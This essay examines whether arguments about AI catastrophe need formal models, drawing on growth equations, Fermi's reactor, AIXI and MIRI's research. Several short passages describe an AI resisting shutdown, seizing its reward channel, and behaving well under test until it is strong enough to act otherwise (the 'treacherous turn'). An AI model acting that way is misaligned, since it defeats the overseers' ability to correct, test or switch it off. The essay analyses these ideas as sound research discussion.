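# Is it a mistake to demand formal rigor about AI systems that have not been built?

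## What does it mean to demand formal rigor about AI systems nobody has built?

The case that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe took shape between about 2000 and 2014, when no existing system was capable enough to test it on. Its best-known proponents were Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gathered the arguments in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Both wrote mostly in ordinary English, using analogies and thought experiments. Some of their readers, including economists, philosophers and computer scientists, wanted numbered premises, equations or a theorem. Some defenders of the case answered that asking for these was a mistake of method, because any precise model of an unbuilt machine has to rest on invented assumptions. The critics replied that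 nobody can test the case unless it can be made precise. Who is right depends partly on what the critics were asking for, which varied among them.

### The classical arguments

Four claims do most of the work in the classical arguments, as the case from those years is now known.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. On this view, making an AI system smarter does not by itself make it kind.

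Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. A machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee still has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot fetch anything once it is off.

Value fragility is the claim that a goal that omits even a small part of what people value can lead to a very bad outcome. A common example is a superhuman AI that runs a paperclip factory and is told to make as many paperclips as possible. It finds a way to turn the whole solar system into paperclips. The owner could add an exception for that, but would not know how many other exceptions were missing.

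The intelligence explosion is rapid growth in capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems, which might make a machine powerful enough for its goals to matter to everyone. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) summarized the case in three claims: there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will then follow via an intelligence explosion, and an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value.

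The intelligence explosion is the oldest of the four ideas and the best example of the style. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, set it out in one paragraph in 1965. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes that paragraph in full. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

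Good's paragraph is persuasive, but it includes no variable for how much each machine improves on the last or how long that takes. A machine that can design a better machine might design one that is only slightly better, or take a very long time to do it. If each generation's improvement is half the size of the one before, the improvements add up to a finite total and progress levels off.

### From prose to tested proof

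Good's paragraph is an informal argument, meaning that it is in ordinary language, with no explicit rules governing its steps. The same idea can be made more rigorous by degrees.

A structured argument has numbered premises and a conclusion. The philosopher David Chalmers gave Good's idea this form in 2010, roughly as follows: (1) there will be AI as intelligent as people; (2) if there is, AI more intelligent than people will follow; (3) if there is AI more intelligent than people, AI far more intelligent than people will follow. The conclusion is that there will be AI far more intelligent than people, and anyone who doubts it has to say which premise is false. As the LessWrong Wiki summarizes the paper, Chalmers based the step past human level on the existence of an extendible method, meaning a way of building AI that designers can keep improving.

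Stating an argument formally also makes its gaps easier to spot. *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, a 2023 attempt at the larger case, starts from the premise that most possible utility functions (numerical descriptions of what an agent prefers) are hostile to human values. It concludes that an unreliable process for picking one will most likely pick a hostile one. That step needs a further premise, that the process picks among utility functions roughly in proportion to how many there are of each kind, because an unreliable process could still heavily favor a small subset of them.

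Some writers attach a probability to each premise. Suppose an argument has five premises, and a reader gives each an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. The probability that all five hold is then $0.8^5$, or about 33 percent. The conclusion is at least that likely, since it could also come true in some other way. The best-known estimate of this kind is in a report that Carlsmith summarized for a Harvard student group in March 2022 (*Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*). People can use these numbers to find where they disagree, but the numbers are still judgments, and someone can announce an 80 percent chance of doom without a model to support it.

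A formal model is a mathematical description whose consequences follow by calculation or deduction, not by judgment. Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reviews a good many, including one that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Let $C$ be the effective size of the computer science community, with people and machines counted together, let $x$ be the computing power that a dollar buys, and let $R$ be the rate of spending on AI. Then

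$$C'(t) = R\,x(t), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log x(t) = A\,C(t).$$

In words, money buys machines that join the research community, and a larger community makes computing power cheapen faster. If $C$ and $x$ both start at 1, the two equations combine into

$$C'(t) = \tfrac{A}{2}\left(C(t)^2 - 1\right) + R.$$

When the growth of $C$ depends on the square of $C$, $C$ becomes infinite at a finite date. Solomonoff counts time from when machines reach roughly human level, and sets $A$ so that computing power per dollar initially doubles every four years. $C$ then becomes infinite after about four and a half years for $R = 1$, eleven years for $R = 0.1$, and a little over 21 years for $R = 0.01$, so cutting spending a hundredfold delays the date by about 17 years. Nobody could have worked out that delay from Good's paragraph. A reader who doubts the result can question the assumption that twice as many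 researchers halve the doubling time.

A proof is a deduction showing that a conclusion holds in a formal model. The simplest growth equation in Sandberg's survey is enough for an example:

$$X'(t) = g\,X(t)^{\varphi}.$$

Here $X$ is the stock of knowledge, $g$ sets the pace, and the exponent $\varphi$ measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the discovery of more. Dividing by $X^{\varphi}$ and integrating gives, for $\varphi > 1$ and a starting stock $X_0$,

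$$X(t) = \left[X_0^{\,1-\varphi} - (\varphi - 1)\,g\,t\right]^{-1/(\varphi-1)}.$$

The bracket shrinks to zero at $t^* = X_0^{\,1-\varphi} / \big((\varphi-1)g\big)$, when knowledge becomes infinite. With $X_0 = 1$ and $g$ at 5 percent a year, that date is 40 years away for an exponent of 1.5 and 200 years away for an exponent of 1.1. If the exponent is exactly 1, knowledge grows at a steady 5 percent a year forever. If it is below 1, the growth rate keeps falling.

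These results are certain, but applying them to the world requires a bridging assumption, the claim that a real system resembles the formal model closely enough for the model's results to hold. Here, the assumption would be that AI research has an exponent above 1 and keeps it over the range that matters. It doesn't require believing in infinite knowledge, since Sandberg compares the model's infinities to those in theories of gravity, which mark the point where the theory stops applying. Sandberg observed that almost any equation with increasing returns will explode, and that the "real issue" is whether models with a strong mapping to reality do so as well.

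The most rigorous case is a proof together with a bridging assumption that somebody has tested. Yudkowsky describes an example, the first nuclear reactor, which was a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in a Chicago rackets court. The reaction would grow on its own once $k$, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, exceeded 1. Enrico Fermi had calculated that the pile would pass that point between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. On December 2, 1942, his team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out in steps, and after each step the neutron count rose and leveled off. Before the last pull, Fermi said that this time the count would keep climbing. With $k$ at 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. Fermi could trust his arithmetic because he already understood how neutrons and uranium atoms behave, and he checked it again with every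 pull of the rod.

### Proving danger and proving safety

Some people who demand formal rigor want whoever is raising the alarm about AI to make a formal case that it is dangerous. Others want whoever plans to build a system to prove that its design is safe. It is easy to confuse these demands, though they are addressed to different people.

Arguments for danger and proofs of safety also have to establish different things. An argument for danger has to show that a bad outcome is fairly likely across the systems people will probably build, but it doesn't have to identify the system or exactly how the outcome would happen. A proof of safety concerns a single design, but it has to cover every situation that design might meet, including those its builders never thought of.

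Failing to prove that an AI system would be safe does not prove that it would be dangerous. MIRI, for instance, looked for a formula describing an agent that would let its operators shut it down but would not try to cause the shutdown itself. This is difficult if the agent maximizes a score. If running scores higher than being off, the agent has a reason to resist shutdown, and if being off scores higher, it has a reason to get itself switched off. An exact tie is hard to arrange and even harder to maintain. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (Bensinger, 2023) quotes MIRI as saying that it tried and failed. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the breadth of human ability.) That failure is an obstacle to one kind of safety proof, but it does not show that such an agent is impossible, much less that the systems companies build will fight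 their operators.

If too little is known about an unbuilt AI to make a formal case that it is dangerous, that is also a reason why nobody can now prove it safe.

### Who asked for what

An early request for models came from a sympathizer. Sandberg, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, ended his survey by remarking on a "notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". The survey contains many equations for explosive growth, but his point was that they describe economies or research communities that grow because they contain more workers, more machines or cheaper computing. Yudkowsky made the same observation about a 1998 model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which computers can do skilled human work and the economy doubles within months, but no agent is smarter than a person. Sandberg wanted a model in which the minds themselves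 get better and so get better at improving minds. He called this perhaps the most important problem in the field and also the hardest, since it seemed to require an understanding of superhuman minds in general, or at least some way to bound their capacities and growth rates.

Yudkowsky, a leading author of the classical arguments, agreed in 2013 that the models were missing and asked for more formality. He proposed that each side write down a curve for the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further an AI improves when it uses its improved intelligence to work on itself. Each side could then state which assumptions it thought the historical record had falsified, using human evolution, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs as evidence.

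In November 2022, Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist spending a year at OpenAI, gave a talk to a student group in Austin, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He explained why he had kept his distance from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, since he first came across it around 2006. He granted for the sake of argument that a superintelligent AI might one day decide to kill everyone, but he could not see what anybody should do about it. Progress in any science, he said, requires either empirical observations, such as experiments, or "a rigorous mathematical theory", if not both. He offered his own field as proof that mathematics can suffice, since people prove theorems about quantum computers that no one has yet managed to build at scale. Alignment seemed to him to have neither the observations nor the theory. Without at least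 one of them, he argued, researchers can't find out that they have taken a wrong turn, and they end up working on whatever the influential figures in the group call important.

So Aaronson's demand was a condition on research more than on belief, and either experiments or mathematics could meet it. By the time he gave the lecture, he thought the experiments were becoming possible, because researchers could test safety measures on OpenAI's text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E. The mathematics lagged behind. Two years later, in *AI Safety and Theoretical Computer Science*, Aaronson (2024) described progress on AI safety as "almost entirely empirical".

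Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, wanted to be convinced of the danger itself. In Marginal Revolution's *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (April 2023), he asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for the leading refereed paper on the risk from AGI, one with "a formal model or calibration of some sort" that worked toward the conclusion that the risk is fairly high. He took the reply to mean that no such paper exists, and people he asked told him the same. He had looked at several papers, including Carlsmith's report, and said they did not come close to counting, so a structured argument with probabilities was not enough for him. He reasoned that if the chance of catastrophe is 99 percent, or 80, or even 30, then "some kind of modeled demonstration of the basic mechanics" must be possible. That inference is weaker than it looks, because people can become confident through many separate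 lines of evidence that point the same way, with no single mechanism they could write down. Bensinger describes the thinking of those who expect ruin in this way, though confidence of this kind leaves an outsider with very little to check.

Cowen was more specific with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who had argued that natural selection would favor AIs over humans and put the probability of doom above 80 percent. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), Cowen suggested building a model, as evolutionary biologists and economists often do, and named two things it should contain. The first was that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, so selection would favor pleasing AIs, at least early on. The second was that people can give AIs contracts, as employers do with staff. In the standard theory, an agent that does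 not mind risk can take on the whole gain or loss from its work, which gives it every reason to do the work well. An agent that dislikes risk needs some insurance, and shirks a little as a result. A model built with these ordinary economic tools might support or contradict Hendrycks's argument. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, later built an economic model in which selection among imperfectly transparent AI systems drives consumption down to catastrophic levels.

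In May 2023, Cowen told Russ Roberts on the podcast *EconTalk*, in an episode he shared on his blog as *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, that in some 20 years of serious discussion nobody had done "a single model". He contrasted this with COVID and climate change, where anyone can look at the models, argue over their assumptions and check them against data. This was a higher standard than the one he had set in April, when he asked for a formal model or a calibration. An economist can write a formal model of almost anything, but the COVID and climate models also have a tested bridging assumption. Epidemiologists had case counts to fit within weeks, and climate scientists have long temperature records, whereas there were no past AI takeovers to fit a model to. Cowen accepts that AI will matter. The Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now* lists him among the signatories of a statement that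 AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years. He wanted a model of the steps from there to disaster.

Chalmers asked for much less. In spring 2023 he asked on Twitter whether there was a canonical source for the argument that AGI would bring ruin, preferably "an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion". When Yudkowsky replied with lists of relevant considerations, Chalmers said he could see "no clear central chain of reasoning" in them. A valid argument with a defense of each doubtful premise would have satisfied him, even without equations or data. Bensinger and others soon offered versions.

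In Chalmers's request, "canonical" may have been the harder requirement to meet. Structured versions of the argument had existed for years, including one of his own, but no single version represented the people who held the view. In December 2023 Barnett (2023), in *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, was still looking for a text to rebut, because he disagreed at many points and could not tell which of them his opponents thought important. In November 2025 Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) still found "no standard argument to respond to", and chose Yudkowsky's new book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as the closest thing to one.

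### How the demand could be an error

A demand for formal rigor may be impossible to meet. If a model of an intelligence explosion requires a theory of superhuman minds, as Sandberg suspected, then critics who insist on such a model may be asking for knowledge that nobody can have yet. Yudkowsky thought researchers understand the range of possible cognitive algorithms far too poorly to predict exactly when growth will take off, as Fermi could predict which pull of the control rod would make his reactor's chain reaction self-sustaining. But he thought they might still be able to determine whether returns on reinvested intelligence are above or below the critical value. Anyone who objects that rigor is impossible therefore has to specify what is impossible. The objection has some force against Cowen's comparison with climate models, but none against Chalmers, who wanted the argument set out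 as a numbered list.

A formal model could leave readers worse informed than prose did, because an equation needs a definite exponent even when its author has no idea what the exponent is. Sandberg found an example in growth economics. In a 2007 paper, Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen counted a model as plausible only if knowledge never becomes infinite in finite time and never starts from zero at a finite date in the past. An exponent above 1 violates the first condition and an exponent below 1 violates the second, which leaves only steady exponential growth. Their conditions excluded an explosion from the start, but a reader who saw only the conclusion might take it for a discovery. In 2008, Hanson tried to guard against invented assumptions of this sort by demanding that forecasts about AI rest on vetted abstractions, which are general concepts or models that specialists have already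 tested on many past cases.

Or the demand might put the burden of proof on the wrong side. In the episode summary that Cowen reposted, he argues that the worriers "need to make a more convincing case", and until they do, development presumably carries on. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten calls this kind of dispute "null hypothesis football", in which one side assumes the risk is zero until someone demonstrates it, the other assumes AI is risky until someone demonstrates that it is safe, and each tells the other to supply the proof. Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI and had written one of the papers that Cowen turned down, doubted that a formal model would "shed much light". In his reply, which Marginal Revolution (2023) printed, he said he had only meant to establish the danger as a credible hypothesis, and that most people who find it credible would want to investigate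 further, whether they put the odds nearer 10 percent or 90. That seems right for research funding, since research is cheap compared with what is at stake. But a halt to AI development would be very expensive, so whether the odds were nearer 10 percent or 90 would matter a great deal in deciding on one.

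## Can a proof or a precise model come before the thing it describes?

A proof can come before the machine it concerns, because people can work out what follows from a definition even if nothing in the world fits it. But they may lack a reason to believe the bridging assumption, that the finished machine will resemble the model. Scientists have sometimes had such a reason years in advance. At other times they thought they had one and were wrong, or they built the machine first and found the theory a century later. Which of these happened depended mostly on what they already knew.

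### Machines that arrived after their theory

Alan Turing defined computation in 1936, twelve years before the first electronic computer to store its own program ran in Manchester. He started from something he could watch, a clerk doing sums on squared paper. The clerk looks at a symbol, writes another according to some rule, and moves to the next square. Turing replaced the clerk with a device that follows a finite table of rules, and proved that no such device can determine, for every program, whether the program will ever stop.

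The modern version of the proof starts by assuming that a program $H$ always answers this question correctly. We can then write a second program, $D$, which reads the text of any program, uses $H$ to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. When $D$ is given its own text, it stops if and only if it runs forever. This is a contradiction, so $H$ cannot exist.

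Turing's bridging assumption was unusually safe because engineers built computers to follow tables of rules and treated any departure from them as a fault to be repaired. The theorem also covers every program, including those nobody has written yet, so Turing did not have to guess which ones would matter. Alonzo Church reached an equivalent definition in the same year, and MIRI (2015), in a statement of its research approach, cites both men as people who worked out the theory of a technology before it existed.

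In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, found a fast way to factor large numbers on a quantum computer, a year before any laboratory demonstrated a logic gate on two quantum bits. He could do this because David Deutsch had defined such a computer in 1985 using quantum mechanics, a theory physicists had been testing since the 1920s. Shor's algorithm assumed there were no errors, but many physicists expected errors to ruin any long calculation. Within a few years Shor and others had found ways to correct errors, and had proved that a quantum calculation of any length is possible if the error rate of each operation stays below a fixed threshold, which experimenters could then compare with the error rates they measured. In 2024 Google reported a chip on which adding quantum bits to the error-correcting code made errors rarer, as the theory predicts for hardware below the threshold.

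The nuclear chain reaction had a precise model before anyone knew of a material that fit it. Herbert Anderson, a physicist who helped build the Chicago pile, wrote in a memoir that Leo Szilard had invented the chain reaction eight years before Fermi produced one. By 1934 Szilard had worked out that the reaction would grow if $k$, the number of new neutrons per neutron, exceeded 1, but he did not know whether any element would do this. He hoped beryllium would, but it did not. His model had no known example until chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938 and physicists found that the splitting atoms gave off extra neutrons.

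Fermi's forecast that the pile would go critical between its 56th and 57th layers, which Yudkowsky uses as an example of successful calculation, depended heavily on measurement. By the count in Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy*, this was the 31st experimental pile. The earlier ones were too small to sustain a reaction, but by July 1942 they had yielded enough data for the physicists to choose a design, according to the eyewitness account in ChemTeam's *The First Atomic File*. Even so, Smyth reports in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's history of the bomb project, that the small piles had given values of $k$ that were too low. The full-sized pile went critical when it was only partly complete, and nobody was hurt because Fermi's team had been taking measurements throughout construction.

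They could do so because a pile gives warning. Uranium always emits a few stray neutrons, and when $k$ is below 1 each of them starts a chain that dies out. Counting the first neutron, the average chain contains

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

neutrons. That is 10 neutrons at $k = 0.9$ and 100 at $k = 0.99$. As the pile nears the critical point the count climbs without limit, so the reciprocal of the count falls toward zero. Leona Woods took readings as the layers went on. Fermi plotted the reciprocal, with a correction for the size of the pile, and extended the line to see where it would reach zero. So he forecast the critical layer by extrapolating from a machine that was already standing in front of him. Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success* describes Walter Zinn and Anderson taking measurements on the evening of December 1, after the last layer was in place,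 and coming away certain of what would happen the next day.

### Two calculations about bombs

In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. If an explosion made the air hot enough, nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release energy. If they released it faster than the hot air lost it, the burning would spread. Physicists on the project did rough calculations before the first test in July 1945 and judged this practically impossible. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished the full written version, Los Alamos report LA-602, in August 1946, after five atomic bombs had gone off.

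LA-602 compared the energy gained with the energy lost at every temperature. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed a rate much higher than they thought realistic. The losses still exceeded the gains. The ratio of losses to gains fell as the temperature rose, but it reached its minimum of about 1.6 only at temperatures that no bomb then under consideration could produce in a large enough volume of air. The physicists acknowledged that their argument was complicated and its experimental basis unsatisfactory, and they recommended more work.

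Los Alamos also designed Castle Bravo, the hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll on March 1, 1954. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, about 40 percent lithium-6 and the rest lithium-7. The designers relied on lithium-6 to produce tritium, which fuses easily, and treated lithium-7 as inert. Under bombardment by fast neutrons, it isn't:

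$$^{7}\mathrm{Li} + n \;\rightarrow\; {}^{3}\mathrm{H} + {}^{4}\mathrm{He} + n.$$

The reaction produces tritium and releases a neutron. The extra tritium fueled the fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium around it. Fallout reached people living on Rongelap Atoll and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

The designers of Castle Bravo knew nuclear physics as well as anyone alive, and their equations were sound except that they left out a term. LA-602 was better able to survive that kind of error, because it only had to show which of two quantities was larger and could push every unknown number in the unfavorable direction. Castle Bravo's designers needed the yield itself, and a best guess has no such margin. But a generous margin protects more against wrong numbers than against reactions nobody has thought of. If the air could burn in some way that LA-602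 did not list, its ratio of 1.6 would be no protection.

### Engines without a theory

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of an English coal mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published the theory of such engines in 1824, showing that no engine working between a hot source and a cold one can turn more than a certain share of the heat into work. Later physicists wrote this limit as $1 - T_c/T_h$, where $T_c$ and $T_h$ are the absolute temperatures of the cold and hot sources. For a boiler at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C, the limit is $1 - 293/373$, or about 21 percent. Newcomen's engines achieved roughly 1 percent, and engineers improved on them for more than a century without knowing how much improvement was possible.

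Steam engine builders could work by trial and error because each failure did limited damage. A bad engine wasted coal, or its boiler burst and killed the people nearby, and then somebody built a better one. Anyone who uses this precedent to argue that AI developers should proceed by trial and error must also assume that the failures will stay small enough to learn from.

Carnot wrongly believed that heat was a fluid, but his limit on engine efficiency survived because it rests on a firmer premise, that no machine can produce work from nothing. The limit applies to every heat engine. Carnot's theory came a hundred years after the first steam engines but before the diesel engine, which Rudolf Diesel worked toward in the 1890s, starting from Carnot's reasoning.

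### Which of these advantages AI researchers have

Shor could rely on tested laws for the parts of a quantum computer. AI researchers also know the physics of the chip a neural network runs on and exactly what arithmetic the network performs, but no known law lets them use that arithmetic to predict what the network will do when someone puts it in charge of a company's accounts.

Fermi's advantage was measurement, and developers can likewise test small models before they train large ones. Yudkowsky's growth-curve proposal would use historical measurements in a similar way. How much such tests help depends on whether the danger has a precursor that grows steadily, as the neutron count did. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn" that would have no such precursor, in which a system behaves well while it is weak because it expects to get its way later. A system that can recognize a test might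 behave differently during it, whereas counting neutrons doesn't change how they behave.

Turing's computers matched his model because engineers built them to match. Some modern software also matches a formal description. In 2009 a team in Australia finished proving that the core of a small operating system, seL4, does what its specification requires. Developers of neural networks instead choose a training procedure and a score, and keep whatever network scores well. MIRI's 2015 statement illustrates what can go wrong with a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One of the winning circuits used none of the capacitors that a human designer would have needed. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If they had tested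 the circuits only in a simulation, they would have missed this, because nobody puts radio reception into a simulation of an oscillator. Even perfect mathematics about the simulated board would not have described the real one.

That leaves results that cover every design, as Turing's and Carnot's did. One result like Turing's already applies to AI. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has some given property of behavior, so a universal safety checker is impossible. It may still be possible to prove a particular AI system safe, because a programmer can write a program so that a proof about it is possible, as the seL4 team did. A theorem that nearly all capable agents seek power would be more useful to someone arguing that AI is dangerous, and several researchers have tried to prove one. But nobody has found a principle about intelligence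 as firm as the impossibility of perpetual motion, which Carnot used in his proof.

### AIXI

The most complete attempt at an exact theory of intelligent agents is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI interacts with its surroundings in turns. On each turn $k$ it takes an action $a_k$ and receives a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward $r_k$. If the last turn is $m$, then on turn $t$ it chooses

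$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,\big[r_t+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that could be generating everything the agent perceives, and $U$ is the computer that runs it. AIXI keeps every program that fits the percepts so far and gives a program of $\ell(q)$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. The rest of the formula covers planning. AIXI adds up the future rewards for each possible course of events, averages these totals using the weights, and takes the action with the highest average, assuming it will also choose well on later turns.

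Nobody can build AIXI. To find all the programs that fit its observations, it would have to determine which programs ever produce an output, and Turing's theorem rules that out. Hutter also defined a limited version, AIXI-*tl*, which considers only programs up to length $l$ and runs each for at most $t$ steps. It needs on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per turn. With programs of only 1,000 bits, about as much text as a short sentence, that is more than $10^{301}$ steps, compared with about $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

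Arbital's *AIXI* compares AIXI to the perfect rolling sphere of a physics course, which no one will ever see but students need to understand before they move on to real balls. (Arbital was an online encyclopedia with a large section on AI alignment, much of it by Yudkowsky.) Because AIXI is defined exactly, people can discover properties that its inventor did not intend. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike proved that with a badly chosen $U$, AIXI can assign such a high probability to being punished for any deviation that it never tries anything new.

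AIXI maximizes the number that arrives through its reward channel, whatever the people who set up the channel intended. The best-known consequence is that, if AIXI can interfere with the channel, the plan with the highest total is probably to take control of it and set the number to its maximum. The Arbital page *Unbounded analysis* treats this as a turning point for the field, because critics now had a formula to point to. When people had made similar complaints about vaguer proposals, the proposer could always answer that he had meant something else.

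The result may not carry over to a neural network trained with rewards. Training adjusts a network so that it does more of what was rewarded, and the resulting network may or may not pursue the reward itself. AIXI also differs from any real machine because its calculation happens outside the world it is reasoning about. The same Arbital page points out that nobody has a formula for the ideal agent if the agent can drop an anvil on its own head. This makes it harder to use AIXI to support the classical arguments, which rely heavily on an AI's interest in its own survival.

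### The case for doing the mathematics early

If AIXI cannot be built, it is reasonable to ask why anyone should study it or anything like it. MIRI spent years on mathematics of this kind, and the fullest defense of that work is *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue Yudkowsky published in 2018. It is set in a world with aircraft and rockets but no Newtonian physics. Alfonso, who knows about aircraft, assumes that people can reach the Moon by pointing a rocket at it and correcting the course along the way. Beth, a mathematician, tells him that nobody yet knows where to point a rocket, even with no wind and perfect engines. Her group is studying how to fire a cannonball so fast that it circles a perfectly round Earth with no atmosphere and returns to where it started. Alfonso objects that no one will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but she wants to understand what an orbit is,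 because better engines will not help until somebody does.

The cannonball stands for a problem that MIRI called tiling agents, which is how an AI system that designs its successor can be confident that the successor will keep the same goals. *Unbounded analysis* explains why exact simulation, the obvious way to check, fails. The first system would have to be larger than the second to simulate it, so each generation would have to be smaller than the last. The system needs some way to trust a successor whose individual decisions it cannot predict, and no one had a satisfactory way to do this even for idealized agents with unlimited time to search for proofs.

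A problem that nobody could solve even with an infinitely fast computer is one that nobody understands yet. Chess is the standard example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He correctly concluded that it had a man inside, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because chess moves, unlike steps in arithmetic, don't follow necessarily from the ones before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by examining every possible continuation of the game. No computer could run it, and Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 1997. But programmers could learn from Shannon's description what a chess machine should approximate, and they could not have begun with only Poe's ideas.

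MIRI's test case in 2015 was a program that would make as much diamond as possible, given a computer the size of Jupiter connected to robotic factories. Nobody knows how to write that program. AIXI's method does not work, because AIXI treats each of its candidate programs as a sealed box that emits percepts and rewards, and a diamond maximizer would have to look inside its model of the world and count the carbon atoms. It would also have to keep recognizing them after learning that atoms consist of smaller particles. By contrast, MIRI thought people could already solve vision and conversation in principle, given unlimited computing power and a tamper-proof way to score the answers. The later success of language models therefore does not refute the diamond argument.

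*Unbounded analysis* describes how this kind of work goes wrong. Nobody can run the program, so mistakes that a computer would quickly expose can last for years. A theorist can simplify away the very thing that made the problem hard, for example by assuming that an AI can simulate its successor exactly. Or the theorist can use one symbol for everything mysterious, such as the "goodness" of a chess move, and write an impressive paper without saying how to calculate it. One warning sign, according to the page, is that the paper was too easy to write.

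The historical precedents are weaker than MIRI made them sound. Turing had clerks to watch, and Shannon had the complete rules of chess. Andrey Kolmogorov, another of MIRI's examples, gave probability its modern axioms in 1933, after gamblers and insurers had used it for centuries. Even Newton, whose physics Beth's world lacks, had the Moon already in orbit and good records of the planets. Each made precise something that already existed. MIRI could fairly answer that reasoning already exists too, since people do it. That supports the hope for a theory of good reasoning, but it gives less reason to think that the theory will describe the first very capable machines.

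### Two reasons to wait

Hanson thought most of this effort was premature. In a 2023 post that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes at length, he argued that attempts to control AI work best when they draw on "actual experience with concrete fielded systems". He wrote that people in 1500 could have done little to work out how to control the organizations and weapons of the twentieth century. He concluded that people today should mostly save their resources for later, or improve control of existing ventures.

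His example is not quite right. Luca Pacioli published an account of double-entry bookkeeping in Venice in 1494, and twentieth-century auditors still used the method to catch managers who misreported their firms' money. But Pacioli was writing down what Venetian merchants already did, so his account in a way supports Hanson's main point that good methods of control come from practice.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts that control is complicated and that people in 1500 could not have planned for it. It disagrees with Hanson about what happens if the first attempt fails. Nobody in 1500 was a decade or two away from a technology that would kill everyone unless they had learned to control it beforehand. Hanson expects the transition to an AI economy to take roughly ten years, which he considers plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal problems. On that assumption, his advice to wait for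 experience is sensible. But if a system can go from harmless to unstoppable between one test and the next, there would be no chance to gain that experience first. The argument about method therefore depends on a forecast that Hanson and the people he was answering had disagreed about since at least 2008.

Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, had doubts about MIRI's work that did not depend on a slow transition. He agreed with MIRI that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory. But in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), he put the chance that MIRI's theory would apply to early advanced systems at about 25 percent. He gave a mature version about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if little other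 safety research took place. He used about 10 percent for his decisions, because other research would take place and he found some of it more promising.

Dewey's main evidence was that he could find no case in which anyone had used a complete theory of this type to predict, explain or fix a problem in an actual AI system. AIXI had been available for well over a decade, and two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that it inspired their work, but MIRI was hoping for much more than that. Dewey also had reviews of five MIRI papers from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Some reviewers found some of the work novel and impressive, but he and his colleagues took the reviews overall as evidence that it would do little to reduce the risk compared with other technical research.

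Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, replied in the comments. He thought AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using, and that Turing, Shannon and Bayes were better examples of useful theory. Contrary to a common picture of what MIRI wanted, he did not expect the code of an AGI to be free of bugs or "literally proven-safe" before it was worth running. He worried about early decisions that look minor and become very hard to reverse. He compared them to the choice, in the early 1970s, to have the C programming language mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still causing security holes more than forty years later. The example shows how a small choice can matter, though engineers learned this from using C.

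Dewey's 25 percent now looks about right or a little high. Companies built today's systems out of neural networks. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, Ngo (2026) writes that AGI has come much closer without anyone learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Soares and Yudkowsky themselves came to regard MIRI's research program as a failure and stopped working on it. So far AI has developed more like the steam engine than the computer.

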